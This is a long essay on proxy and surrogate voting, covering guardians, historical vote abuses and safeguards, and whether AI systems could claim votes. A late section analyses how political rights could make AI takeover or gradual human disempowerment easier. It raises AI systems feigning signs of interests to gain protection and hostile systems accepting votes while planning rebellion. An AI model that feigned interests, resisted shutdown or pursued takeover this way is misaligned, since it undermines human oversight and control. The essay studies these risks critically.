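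Barclay's argument lets Nussbaum's guardian describe her vote more honestly. The mother would say that she doesn't know what her daughter would choose and is voting for what she thinks will be good for her. But the argument doesn't show that she should vote. Someone has to decide whether Steve gets the tube, because waiting is itself a decision and he may choke, whereas nobody has to cast the daughter's vote. Barclay's earlier view of voting was much stricter than Nussbaum's. She thought that people should have all the information and discussion they need before an election, but that everyone should then have to mark the ballot alone.

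That rule would stop guardians from taking over votes. However, it would also prevent people who know whom they want to elect but can't hold a pen from voting, which seems a serious drawback.

### Guardians as proxies

Kleinfeld and Sachs care less about whose decision the vote expresses. They would let a general guardian vote on behalf of a member of the political community who has no vote because of age or incapacity. The guardian must be able to define the member's interests and act on them, and must be a voter in the same community. The mother in the family of four meets these conditions for her daughter.

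They think incapacitated adults need protection even more than children do. A child will grow up and vote, and politicians at least claim to care about her parents. An adult like the daughter will stay in her position and may have no natural protector. The number of such adults is also likely to rise. They cite a projection that as many as 15 million Americans, nearly 4 percent of the population, will have dementia by 2050. Many of them, though, will have voted for decades and left some record of their views.

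Kleinfeld and Sachs answer the objection that a proxy demeans the person by arguing that the insult comes from the ban on voting. They agree that taking a vote from a competent adult and giving it to someone else would be a grave wrong. But their proposal takes existing bans as given, and they argue that a proxy is better than no vote while a ban lasts.

This is a reasonable answer for the daughter, but not for everyone the bans cover. Jill Doe, who challenged Maine's ban, had strong political opinions. If a relative had been her guardian, the proposal would have let that relative vote against the candidate she wanted. To avoid this, a state would first have to find out who can't choose even with help, and give everyone else their votes back.

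Jill Doe's actual guardian was a state department, so under the proposal nobody would have voted on her behalf. Kleinfeld and Sachs exclude institutions such as nursing homes and mental hospitals, as well as social workers and therapists, whose jobs require professional distance. They say that people in institutional care would still benefit, because they share many interests with people whose guardians could vote. That may be true of disability benefits, but it is less obvious for how institutions are run, since a family whose daughter lives at home may not think much about that.

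Khorasanee and Carter want the helper to be distant from the person being helped, because distance keeps the helper's own idea of what is good for that person out of the decision. This suits a helper who is trying to find out what the person thinks. Kleinfeld and Sachs reject distance in a proxy for the same reason, since a proxy has to decide what is good for the person, can rely only on their own idea of it, and so needs to know the person very well.

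### What a surrogate vote would need

When a surrogate votes for someone, these writers would ask whether that person belongs to the community that is voting, whether anyone can know her interests, and whether the surrogate is accountable to anyone.

| View | Membership | Knowing her interests | Whom the proxy answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum | Equal citizenship, whatever her abilities | Her guardian judges them | The guardian has a duty to her, with no separate check on the vote |
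| Kleinfeld and Sachs | Citizenship, with incapacity as the only bar to voting | Her general guardian has authority to define them | The court that appointed the guardian, though not for how the guardian votes |
| Khorasanee and Carter | Equal citizenship | She must help to form the preference; they leave open a guardian's vote if she can't respond | Inspectors and other aides |
| Political care | Membership in a community that owes her care | A carer learns her preferences over a long relationship | Other people who watch for signs that the trust is genuine |
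| Barclay, on surrogate decisions in general | Not at issue in medical decisions | The surrogate consults her wishes and admits what she can't know | The surrogate explains her reasons openly |
| Wasserman and McMahan | Moral equality doesn't by itself bring a right to vote | A surrogate may know them well enough | No form of accountability would make the vote her own |

Membership is the easiest condition for the daughter to meet, because she is a citizen. Her interests can be partly known. Her mother can tell that she needs good care and gets upset when the staff keep changing, which are reasons to prefer a party that would pay care workers properly. They give little basis for choosing between foreign or tax policies, but a general election vote covers all of these issues at once. A surrogate vote would therefore be easier to justify in a referendum on disability services than in a general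 election.

Accountability is the hardest condition to meet. The safeguards that Khorasanee and Carter recommend depend on the voter's responses. If the voter never reacts to questions, an inspector watching a video would learn only what the aide said. The mother could write down her reasons before the election, but a secret ballot would hide whether she had followed them. A state could make capture easier to detect by giving her a separate ballot for her daughter and letting an inspector see it, but anyone who had paid her for the vote would also want to see that ballot.

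## How have people gained power from others' votes, and what rules prevent it?

A person can gain political power from others without voting on their behalf. A country may count people who cannot vote when it shares out seats by population, which gives their neighbours extra seats. It may also assume that a husband's vote covers his wife, or let an employer choose which of its workers vote. All of these have happened, and employers still choose voters in the City of London.

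### Counting people who could not vote

The United States Constitution of 1787 gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its population. The count included all free people except "Indians not taxed", plus "three fifths of all other Persons", meaning slaves, who had no vote.

The three-fifths fraction began in a tax proposal. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022), Congress sought in 1783 to divide its expenses among the states by population. Northerners wanted slaves to count, which would have raised the southern states' bills, while southerners insisted that slaves were property and should not count. They compromised on three-fifths, and eleven of the thirteen states ratified the change, but that was not enough for it to take effect. Four years later, when the count would affect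 how many seats each state got in Congress, southern delegates wanted to count every slave and northern delegates wanted to count none.

Virginia shows how much the fraction mattered. The 1790 census, reproduced in Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*, counted 454,983 free people and 292,627 slaves there. Adding three-fifths of the slaves, or 175,576, raised the state's official population to 630,559. In 1792, the U.S. Congress' *An Act for apportioning Representatives among the several States* gave each state one member for every 33,000 people. Virginia's population divided by 33,000 is 19.1, and Congress rounded down, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Apportionment Legislation 1790* calls the Jefferson method, so the state had 19 seats.

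| How Virginia's slaves count | Official population | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 454,983 | 13 |
| Three-fifths (the actual rule) | 630,559 | 19 |
| In full | 747,610 | 22 |

Pennsylvania had almost as many free people as Virginia, 430,636, but fewer than 4,000 slaves, and it received 13 seats. Virginia had a seat for about every 23,900 free people, and Pennsylvania had one for every 33,100. If Congress had kept the same ratio of people to seats but counted no slaves in any state, the House would have had 90 members instead of 105, and Virginia's share would have fallen from 18 percent to 14. New York, which had more than 21,000 slaves, would also have lost a seat.

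Slaves would have been better off if the three-fifths clause had not counted them at all, because counting them gave slave states more House seats. People often misread the clause as saying that a slave was worth three-fifths of a free person. A full count would have given three more seats to Virginia and one each to Maryland, North Carolina and South Carolina, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation in U.S. House* (2021). The clause also increased those states' votes for president, because a state's number of presidential electors depends partly on its House seats.

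The extra power went to Virginia's voters as a group, including those who owned no slaves. In the same way, counting children now gives Connecticut a seat that other people vote to fill. The number of seats doesn't show whether the people counted benefit. Connecticut's voters include the children's parents, who mostly want them to do well, whereas many of Virginia's voters had a direct financial interest in continuing to enslave the people who were counted.

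Abolition increased the imbalance for a time. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 counted former slaves in full, and by the early twentieth century southern states were keeping most Black citizens from voting while still holding the House seats gained by counting them. The amendment's second section required that a state that denied men the vote lose representation in proportion, but Congress never enforced it.

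### The husband's vote and the father's

The philosopher James Mill thought that some people could safely go without a vote. In his essay "Government", written in the 1820s for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, he argued that representative government works only if the electors share the interests of the whole community. Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government* reproduces the passage where he wrote that people whose interests are "indisputably included in those of other individuals" could be "struck off without inconvenience". He thought children's interests were included in their parents', and women's in their fathers' or husbands'.

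James Mill wanted elections because he thought people with power over others will use it for themselves, but he didn't explain why husbands would be different. In 1825 William Thompson, working with Anna Wheeler, published a book-length reply, which pointed out that many women had neither a father nor a husband whose interests could include theirs. Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, later called the exclusion of women as great an error as any that his father's essay attacked.

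Like Mill, Kleinfeld and Sachs think that parents can be trusted with a child's interests. Mill concluded from this that children needed no votes, while Kleinfeld and Sachs conclude that parents need more votes. If Mill was wrong to trust a father, giving that father more votes makes the error worse.

In Algeria, men have voted in place of women who were legally entitled to vote. Women had gained the vote a few years before independence in 1962, and every later election law let them vote on the same terms as men. They voted in separate polling stations, but *Impact du pluralisme juridique sur le statut des femmes* (Graba, 2013) describes how, at certain periods, men and even teenage boys crowded into these stations with several voter cards each and voted for their female relatives.

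Some Algerian commentators compared this to the role of the *wali*, the male guardian who concluded a woman's marriage contract for her. They said families had extended his authority from marriage to politics. No court had taken away these women's vote because it found them incapable of using it. Many of them could presumably have said which party they preferred, unlike people who need a guardian to choose for them because they can't form a choice.

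Parliament restricted the practice in stages. A 1989 law required anyone voting for a relative to hold a formal proxy and narrowed the range of relatives who could hold one. According to Graba, it also limited each person to five proxies, though Human Rights Watch's *Algeria* gives the limit as three in 1990. Husbands and wives could still vote for each other without a proxy. This exemption applied equally to both sexes in law, but women's groups expected it to work against wives, whom the 1984 family code required to obey their husbands.

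In 1991 Parliament abolished family voting but kept an exception for spouses. The president referred that exception to the Constitutional Council, which struck it down on 28 October, a date confirmed by the Cour constitutionnelle's *Statistiques (bilan conseil)* (2022). The Council reasoned that voting is a right each citizen exercises personally and that proxies are acceptable only as an exception, whereas a blanket permission for spouses made them routine.

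The election law of 1997 repeated that voting is personal and secret. Graba reports that women now go to the polls, although the older custom survives in places. We can't tell from turnout alone how much the ruling contributed, because Algeria was also moving from one-party to multiparty politics and its women were becoming better educated.

### Votes that follow a workforce

Companies choose voters in the City of London, the old financial district, which has its own council. Britain abolished business votes in all other local elections in 1969. An Act of 2002 extended the City's business votes to more kinds of organisation and tied the number of voters each organisation could choose to the size of its workforce.

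An organisation with up to nine workers in the City may appoint one voter. With ten to fifty workers, it may appoint one for every five. With more than fifty, it may appoint ten, plus one for every fifty workers beyond the first fifty. A firm with 30 workers there may therefore appoint six voters, a firm with 500 may appoint 19, and a firm with 5,000 may appoint 109.

The firm picks these voters, usually from employees who have worked for it in the City for at least a year. It can't lawfully tell them how to vote, and their ballots are secret, but a firm that knows its staff can choose people who are likely to agree with it. The City encourages firms to appoint voters who reflect their whole workforce, but this helps only if firms choose to do so. Foreign workers whose nationality bars them from serving as voters still count toward the size of the workforce, so here too some people can increase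 the number of votes that others cast.

The City had only about 8,600 residents at the 2021 census, but several hundred thousand people work there. Defenders of the business vote usually argue that without some form of it, those residents would control the council of a major financial centre. This is a good reason to give workers a say, but it doesn't explain why employers should choose which workers vote. Workers could elect those voters themselves, or the City could choose them by lot.

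The formula also limits how far a large firm can dominate. A firm with fifty workers gets one voter for every five of them, while the firm of 5,000 gets one for about every 46. But any formula like this gives more voters to a workforce split among several firms. If the 5,000 people worked for a hundred separate companies of fifty, those companies could appoint 1,000 voters instead of 109. Each company would have to genuinely occupy premises in the City, and the rent is probably a better deterrent than the formula.

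### Ballots in care homes

People in care homes often depend on staff for their post, their glasses and their transport, so staff can easily influence a resident's vote. In 2020 the attorney general of Texas charged a social worker with 134 offences, alleging that she had submitted voter registration forms for 67 residents of a state-run home for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities without their signature or effective consent. Charges are not proof, and these concerned registration rather than completed ballots, but they show how many potential voters one employee can reach.

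A dispute in Wisconsin is harder to interpret. The state normally sends pairs of officials, called special voting deputies, to take ballots into care homes and help residents who ask. When homes shut out visitors during the pandemic in 2020, the state elections commission told local clerks to mail the ballots instead. The sheriff of Racine County later said that 42 residents of one home had voted that November, compared with about ten in a usual election, and that the families of eight thought their relatives had been incapable of voting. He wanted the commissioners prosecuted, but the district attorney declined to charge them.

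The rise in turnout is suspicious, though a presidential election and ballots delivered to the bedside would both raise turnout. The families' opinions also don't settle whether the votes were lawful, because in Wisconsin, as in most American states, residents keep the right to vote unless a court has found them incompetent to use it. The important distinction, whether the staff helped residents choose or chose for them, can't be determined from a completed ballot.

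Criminal cases give only a minimum count of this kind of abuse. A resident with dementia may not notice that someone has used her ballot, or may not be believed if she complains, and relatives rarely see the ballot. Staff can also do harm by keeping residents from voting. After an election in Philadelphia in 2003, Jason Karlawish, the critic of proxy voting, and several colleagues telephoned nursing and assisted-living homes there. Nearly a third reported that residents who wanted to vote had been unable to, mostly because of procedural problems such as registration. A rule that deters staff from handling ballots could easily make this problem worse.

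### Four kinds of safeguard

Lawmakers have tried to prevent the misuse of other people's votes in four main ways.

| Safeguard | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of interested parties | France bars guardians and care-home staff from holding a protected adult's proxy | A relative who is not the guardian may have interests of his own |
| Caps | Britain limits the number of people for whom one person may vote | The proxy can still misuse each vote within the limit |
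| Secrecy | An official ballot that the voter marks alone | Secrecy also hides what a proxy does |
| Inspection | Wisconsin sends officials into care homes | Inspectors may be absent, or may see nothing unusual |

#### Excluding interested parties

When France restored the vote to all adults under guardianship in 2019, it added article L72-1 to its electoral code, which limits whom a protected adult may appoint as her proxy. She can't appoint her guardian or any professional guardian. She also can't appoint the owners, managers, employees or volunteers of a home or care service that looks after her, or a paid helper who works in her home. The list covers most of the people she depends on from day to day, apart from relatives and friends. For example, a brother who isn't her guardian may hold her proxy even if he expects to inherit her house.

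Section 208 of the American Voting Rights Act, which Congress added in 1982, lets a voter who needs help voting because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write get it from "a person of the voter's choice". She may choose anyone except her employer, an agent of her employer, or an officer or agent of her union. Congress wanted to exclude people who can threaten a voter's livelihood. Section 208 therefore allows a nursing-home resident to choose an aide, who is not her employer, or a guardian.

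North Carolina tried to add an exclusion similar to France's by making it a crime for care-home staff to help residents with absentee ballots. Disability Rights North Carolina, an advocacy group, sued, and in 2022 a federal court ruled that the ban conflicted with section 208. Some residents have no relative nearby and trust an aide more than anyone else, so the ban would have left them with help from a stranger or nobody. American law protects a choice that French law forbids. The comparison is inexact, though, because the French article is mainly about proxies, who cast the vote out of the voter's sight, while section 208 is about helpers, whom the voter can usually watch.

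The main reason to exclude a helper is that they have both the opportunity and the motive for abuse. Counts of abuse before and after the rule would be better evidence, but the first count would miss any abuse that nobody had detected. Algeria's history gives some indirect support for exclusion. Parliament's restrictions on family proxies would have achieved little if every husband had kept his automatic right to vote for his wife, so removing that right closed the largest loophole.

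#### Capping the number of votes

British voters may appoint a proxy, and until 2023 one person could vote on behalf of any number of close relatives, plus two other people. The Elections Act 2022 limits this to four voters, at most two of whom may be ordinary voters living in the country. The rest must be overseas voters or people such as soldiers serving abroad. France is stricter, and lets a person act for at most two other voters, only one of whom may have made the appointment in France.

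A cap limits how much one dishonest person can gain. Under the British rule for domestic voters, somebody who wants to control forty proxy votes needs at least nineteen accomplices, any of whom might reveal the scheme. That is useful in a council election that a few dozen votes could decide. But a cap doesn't protect a wife whose husband holds only her proxy, which is why Algeria's limit of three or five left the women's groups dissatisfied.

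Caps also work badly for surrogate votes. A mother who voted for each of her five children would break the British limit, though her motives are no worse than those of a mother of two. Arkansas has had a similar problem with its rule that one person may assist no more than six voters. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that this cap interfered with the choice of helper that section 208 guarantees, because an interpreter or a trusted neighbour may be the only suitable helper for more than six people. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2025 on the ground that private groups can't sue under section 208, so the conflict between the cap and the voter's choice remains.

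#### Keeping the ballot secret

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from Chile. Before 1958, Chilean parties printed their own ballots, so landowners could hand one to each tenant who worked on their estates and see that he used it. That year the state introduced a single official ballot, which voters marked in private. Landowners still had power over their tenants' jobs and homes, but they could no longer check how the tenants voted. *Land and Power* (2008), by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, compares voting before and after the reform. Right-wing parties had received much more support in areas with many such tenants than in other areas, and this difference disappeared after the reform.

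Ballot secrecy protects voters who can mark their own ballot or tell an honest helper how to mark it. Britain extended this protection in the Ballot Secrecy Act 2023, which makes it an offence to accompany another voter into a polling booth, or to stand near one, with the intention of influencing their vote. Such a law might well have helped the women in Algeria's polling stations if they had held the cards themselves. When someone else casts the vote, as a surrogate would, secrecy protects that person instead, because neither the dependent nor anyone else can check how they voted.

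#### Letting someone look

Wisconsin's deputies work in pairs, normally one from each of the two main parties, so that each can watch the other. They see how a resident responds when she receives her ballot, which nobody could learn by examining the ballot later. The events in Racine County are only weak evidence of what can happen without deputies, because the pandemic changed much else about that election and nobody established that staff had made the residents' choices for them.

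Officials can also look for fraud in the pattern of results, without seeing how anyone voted. This exposed a large fraud in 2018, when a political operative in North Carolina ran a scheme to collect voters' absentee ballots for the Republican candidate in a congressional race. In Bladen County, registered Republicans had returned 19 percent of the mail ballots, yet the Republican candidate won 61 percent of the mail vote. Investigators found witnesses who admitted to collecting ballots and filling in some of the blanks, and the state elections board ordered a new election. The total looked wrong because one team had handled so many ballots, so this method would not detect a guardian who captured a single vote.

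## Do AI systems have the kind of claim that proxy votes are meant to serve?

A surrogate can serve or betray a dependent only if the dependent has interests. A six-year-old and a woman with advanced dementia both have interests, but nobody knows whether any AI system does. Even if a system had interests, it might not belong to the community holding the election, and if it did, it might not need anyone to vote on its behalf.

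### Why being affected is not enough

Governments already make decisions that affect AI systems, for example by regulating how people may use them, so the all-affected and all-subjected principles might seem to give these systems a say. In 2022 two political theorists tested both principles on the case of AI and argued that neither can settle who belongs to the demos until its supporters explain what kinds of thing it applies to.

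Supporters of the all-affected principle have to say which interests count. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, pursues a goal, so in a thin sense it has an interest in whatever helps it win. But a virus has an interest in spreading in much the same sense, and if every interest counted, the virus would have a claim to a say in vaccination policy. The theorists use the term political patiency for having the properties that make one's interests count politically, regardless of one's abilities.

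One proposal counts only beings that can form and revise plans for their own lives. It fits current practice well, because it excludes children, most animals and many people with intellectual disabilities. But it seems to imply that their interests deserve no political consideration, even from people who can vote, which is much harder to accept than denying them a vote. The theorists prefer a lower standard, the capacity for conscious experience. A six-year-old and many animals meet it, but AlphaZero presumably doesn't.

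The all-subjected principle needs a different addition, because only an agent of some kind can be subject to a law. Being "subject" might just mean having rights or duties in law, which lawyers call legal personality. Lawmakers can confer this on almost anything, and India and New Zealand have extended it to rivers. Being subject to a law might also require the ability to obey it. A river can't obey, and a 2017 study of self-driving cars found that even Dutch traffic law was too vague and contradictory for software to follow reliably. On the most demanding reading, a subject must be able to recognise the law as legitimate. People avoid both jumping off tall buildings and committing murder, and the two habits look alike from outside, but people believe that a rule binds them only in the case of murder.

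In 2022 the theorists were unsure whether AI systems would ever meet this last condition. Language models can now argue at length about whether a law is fair, but they could do so without believing in its legitimacy. The reading based on legal personality has a different fault. The principle was supposed to determine who belongs to the demos, but this reading lets a legislature decide that by statute. Companies are also legal persons with duties, yet the City of London is unusual in giving them any part in elections.

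The theorists conclude that members need both patiency and political agency, the capacity to form political judgments or act on them. Supporters of the all-affected principle usually want to give people control over decisions, which only an agent can exercise. Supporters of the all-subjected principle want to protect freedom, which matters only to a being with an interest in it. But strictly requiring both would exclude the six-year-old in the family of four, and probably his sister. Anyone who favours surrogate votes has to separate the two conditions, so that patiency makes someone a member and a proxy supplies the missing agency.

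### Three kinds of system

That separation would give different results for a program that plans a supermarket's deliveries, a simulated animal that can feel distress but doesn't know what a law is, and a digital mind that has experiences and can argue about taxes.

| System | Has experiences | Can form political judgments | What a proxy could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery planner | No | No | Nothing, because it has no interests that count |
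| Simulated animal | Yes | No | Judgment about its interests |
| Digital mind | Yes | Yes | Little, because it could vote for itself |

If an engineer gave the delivery planner an excellent grasp of politics, it would have a kind of agency. But on the view that experience is what counts, elections would still make no difference to it, so a proxy would have nobody to represent.

The simulated animal is in much the same position as a very young child or a dog, and a surrogate would at least have interests to represent. But the comparison also weakens the animal's claim, because hardly anyone wants to give votes to dogs, or to Wasserman and McMahan's wolves. The capacity for experience may be enough to make cruelty to a being wrong without being enough to entitle it to a vote.

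The digital mind has the strongest claim to a vote, though it needs a proxy least. Commercial AI assistants are hard to place in the table because they can discuss politics fluently, but nobody has shown that they experience anything. Despite this fluency, they look more like the delivery planner than the simulated animal.

### A digital mind that could vote for itself

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a working digital model of a human brain, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. By then the science of consciousness strongly suggests that a perfect brain emulation would have experiences like a human's, and Emma comes to think at least as well as a normal adult. OpenMind deceives her during safety tests, edits her goals and sells her labour. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways this plausibly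 wrongs her, including disenfranchisement.

They argue that denying Emma a say over arrangements that affect her plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with abilities like hers have a significant interest in having one. Her mind is like an ordinary adult's, so she appears to have a similar interest in taking part in politics. Laws and social rules shape her circumstances, but she can't vote, own property or sign a contract of her own accord. OpenMind doesn't even let her develop political views, for fear of angering customers.

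This is persuasive about Emma, mainly because the story assumes the answers to the hard questions. It shows that being digital is not by itself a good enough reason to exclude a mind like a person's, but it gives no evidence that such a mind exists. Bradley and Saad say that detailed brain emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, and that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons.

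They also discuss Antony, an imaginary successor to current AI models, and argue that he would merit moral consideration because there is a reasonable chance that he has interests. Their examples of wrongs that would be hard to avoid in making such systems safe include destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and stunting, but not disenfranchisement. Since these are only examples, the omission may mean little, but there is a good reason to treat votes differently.

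Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like a person's would oblige OpenMind to justify what it does to her. Such caution makes sense for pain, because if a company avoids causing what might be pain and the system turns out to feel nothing, it has only wasted some time and money. But giving a vote to a system that has no interests takes away part of other people's say in how their country is run, and those people certainly have interests.

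Emma also complains that she has no vote of her own, and a proxy would do little to address that. Bradley and Saad similarly think that appointing a welfare officer inside OpenMind to defend her interests may be necessary but is far from sufficient, because OpenMind can't secure her representation in the wider political system.

### What anyone knows about AI consciousness

Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues used several leading theories of human consciousness to draw up a list of features to look for in AI systems. One theory, for example, ties consciousness to a "global workspace", which broadcasts information to many parts of a system at once. According to Bradley and Saad, Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed features.

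Opinion still varies widely. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness. They add that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that its resemblance to a swarm makes this problem worse. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model Claude "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

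Expert surveys from before the current generation of models were about whether AI could be conscious in general. In 2020 about 50 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22 percent rejected or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists published in 2022, 67 percent thought that machines could be conscious and 12 percent thought they could not. Someone could say yes in both surveys and still believe that no system running in 2026 feels anything. Bradley and Saad also cite a 2024 survey of the public in which younger people were more concerned about the suffering of language models, though people can have this concern without supporting legal rights for the models, let alone votes.

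Asking AI systems doesn't help much. Unlike Jill Doe, who told her psychiatrist whom she wanted as president, they are trained by companies with a commercial interest in what they say. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two such interests. Customers want relatable companions, so companies will probably make systems that act as if they have feelings. But it would be awkward for a business if its systems had moral status, so developers also have reason to train them to deny that they are sentient or to say that they enjoy serving people. Either answer is therefore some evidence of what the developer wanted.

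### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American legislators have moved to rule out AI personhood before the science of AI consciousness is settled. The Regulatory Review lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee's legislature had passed one by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022. Some of the bills would declare that AI is not conscious, while others would only stop the law from treating it as a person.

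The sponsors are motivated mainly by religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm, rather than by concern about elections. One Missouri bill would declare AI nonsentient, stop it from owning property, marrying or managing a company, and make the owner or user responsible for any harm (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026). A Kentucky proposal would stop people from escaping punishment because they used AI to commit a crime (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026).

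Accountability doesn't require a ruling on sentience. The law can make dog owners pay for the damage their dogs do without declaring that dogs feel nothing. Both The Regulatory Review and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* call legal declarations that AI isn't sentient premature, and the second points out that lawmakers can't resolve a scientific and philosophical question by voting on it. A later legislature can repeal such a law, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it says that every one closes the question permanently.

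*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Embryos can't reason, so those legislators evidently weren't basing personhood on intelligence. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. His objection is that AI isn't the sort of thing that could have a vote, not that it is badly informed.

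### Doubts about competence and doubts about membership

Arguments over human dependents have mostly been about competence. Maine's officials doubted that Jill Doe could vote sensibly, but they never questioned her citizenship. Kleinfeld and Sachs likewise assume a six-year-old's membership.

For capable AI systems, the main doubt is whether they are members of the political community. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that by early 2025 the best language models outscored PhD-level experts on difficult science questions. Such a model could almost certainly pass Paul Appelbaum's interview about an imaginary election. But Appelbaum and his colleagues designed the interview for people whose membership nobody questioned, so a good score would show that the model could handle the questions, but not whether it had any claim to a say in the election.

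Better science might one day show whether an AI system has interests, but it would not necessarily show which country, if any, the system belongs to. In Kleinfeld and Sachs's example, a German who lives near an American base has no claim to an American vote, however much the elections affect him. A conscious AI system might have an even weaker connection to any one place, since it could run in data centres in three countries on the same day. Someone who thinks only citizens should vote could accept that the system suffers and still deny it a vote. Citizenship matters much less to a supporter of the all-affected principle, so evidence that the system has experiences would largely establish its claim.

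A proxy doesn't remove either doubt. A child already has a place in the community, so a parent can supply the judgment the child lacks. If the German asked an American friend to vote for him, that wouldn't strengthen his claim, and it would give the friend two votes.

### Could dependence take the place of incapacity?

A capable system might also need a proxy if its developer has shaped its political opinions so thoroughly that its vote would in effect be the developer's. OpenMind, for example, deletes Emma's belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems whenever she starts to form it. If Emma then voted for a party that promised to keep AI systems under human control, few people would take this as her considered opinion. An independent proxy might represent her better than her own vote would.

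The human cases offer little support for this. Chile protected dependent tenants with a secret ballot, and a Spanish judge took the vote away from a young woman who seemed too easily influenced, but neither remedy gave the choice to somebody else. Secrecy wouldn't help Emma, though, because OpenMind influences her before she reaches the polling booth.

Parents also shape their children's opinions, and an 18-year-old's vote still counts in full if he agrees with his father. But he has also had teachers and friends who disagreed with his father, and his father can't erase his conclusions. The philosopher Christian List argues that AI systems above a certain threshold of autonomy are agents in their own right, distinct from the people who designed or operate them. If a system reached that threshold and belonged to the demos, it would have a case for casting its own vote. Dependence could justify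 a proxy only for a system below the threshold.

The proxy would then have to know what was good for a system whose wishes someone else had installed. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft invented by the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its designers made it long to dive into the sun, and it will feel intense pleasure as it sends back its last data and dissolves. In a referendum on banning such missions, a proxy who voted for the ban would go against the probe's deepest wish, but voting against it might only serve the designers. A mother deciding for her six-year-old has more to go on, because his need for food, company and schooling doesn't depend on what anyone trained him to want.

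A proxy might still be able to represent an AI system on a narrow question. If scientists could tell that a certain kind of training caused a system pain, a proxy could vote against that training without determining what the system would want if it were free. As with the daughter, a proxy vote would be easier to defend on a single question than in a general election. Dependence could therefore help justify a proxy vote for an AI system, as incapacity does for a person, but only if the system had already established a claim to be represented.

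### Could political rights help AI systems take control?

The case against giving AI systems any political weight begins with uncertainty about their standing. If they have no interests, every vote cast in their name dilutes the votes of people who do. The promise of votes would also make the uncertainty worse. Bradley and Saad warn that if the law protects systems that show signs of having interests, systems without interests could acquire those signs to gain protection. Developers would have a reason to help them do so if votes were at stake.

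Even if AI systems did have interests, giving them political weight could still be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that digital beings with genuine moral standing should have political representation, though one vote for each instance would reward whichever systems copied themselves fastest. It also warns that freedoms for AI systems could make a takeover easier, because the systems would start from a stronger position. Those freedoms might also speed up gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one task after another to more capable systems until people have little influence left, even if the systems never revolt.

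Giving AI systems votes seems riskier than giving them most other rights, such as the right to hold a bank account, because voters help choose the officials who decide whether anyone may shut the systems down. Political rights would also be hard to withdraw, because the new voters would have a say in whether to withdraw them. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, just over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Hoel and Aguirre call the idea of granting personhood to frontier systems "both unjustified and disastrous".

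But rights could also make AI systems safer. A system that can pursue its goals openly, and expects decent treatment, has less reason to deceive people or try to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point alongside its warning, and the argument can be extended to votes. A clever system would know that a developer can easily break a promise to a group with no power. A system as wary as Kleinfeld and Sachs of leaving its interests to others might trust a promise more if it had some votes to defend it.

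This is a good argument for letting a system own property, or for promising not to delete one that cooperates, but it is less convincing for votes. A tiny share of the vote would protect a system so little that it would have almost as much reason to rebel as before. A share large enough to change that would probably also be large enough to threaten human control. The bargain also works only if people can tolerate the system's goals, since a hostile system could accept the votes and keep planning to rebel.

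It also requires the system to control its own votes. If the company that runs it decides how to cast them, the system gains nothing from them, so it loses nothing by rebelling.

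## What would happen if operators voted for the AI systems they run?

Suppose a town of 100,000 voters is electing a mayor, and the main issue is whether a local data centre may expand. The candidate who opposes the expansion wins by 50,500 votes to 49,500. Now suppose the town had extended Kleinfeld and Sachs's rule for parents to AI systems, so that a resident who runs AI systems casts one vote for herself and one for each instance she runs. If one resident on the losing side ran 2,000 instances, she would cast 2,001 votes, and her candidate would win by 51,500 to 50,500.

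Kleinfeld and Sachs do not propose that operators vote for AI systems, and they exclude institutions as proxies, which would rule out most companies that run these systems. The example assumes that the instances are members of the political community and that their operator is a human resident, to show that the rule fails even under those conditions.

The operator might sincerely believe that her instances, if they have interests at all, would benefit from more computers, but an operator who only wanted her business to grow would cast the same 2,001 votes.

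Her instances' votes make up less than 2 percent of the total, but they decide the election because they all go to the same candidate. Two thousand children would have had many different parents, who could have reversed the result only by giving more than 1,500 of the children's 2,000 votes to the losing candidate.

Kleinfeld and Sachs's half-vote rule would help a little. If the model's developer registered as a second "parent", the operator would cast only 1,000 votes for her instances, and the election would be tied at 50,500 votes each unless the developer cast its own half. But if many local firms used the developer's model, the developer would have half a vote for every instance they ran, and could easily have more votes than any operator.

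### What the votes would cost

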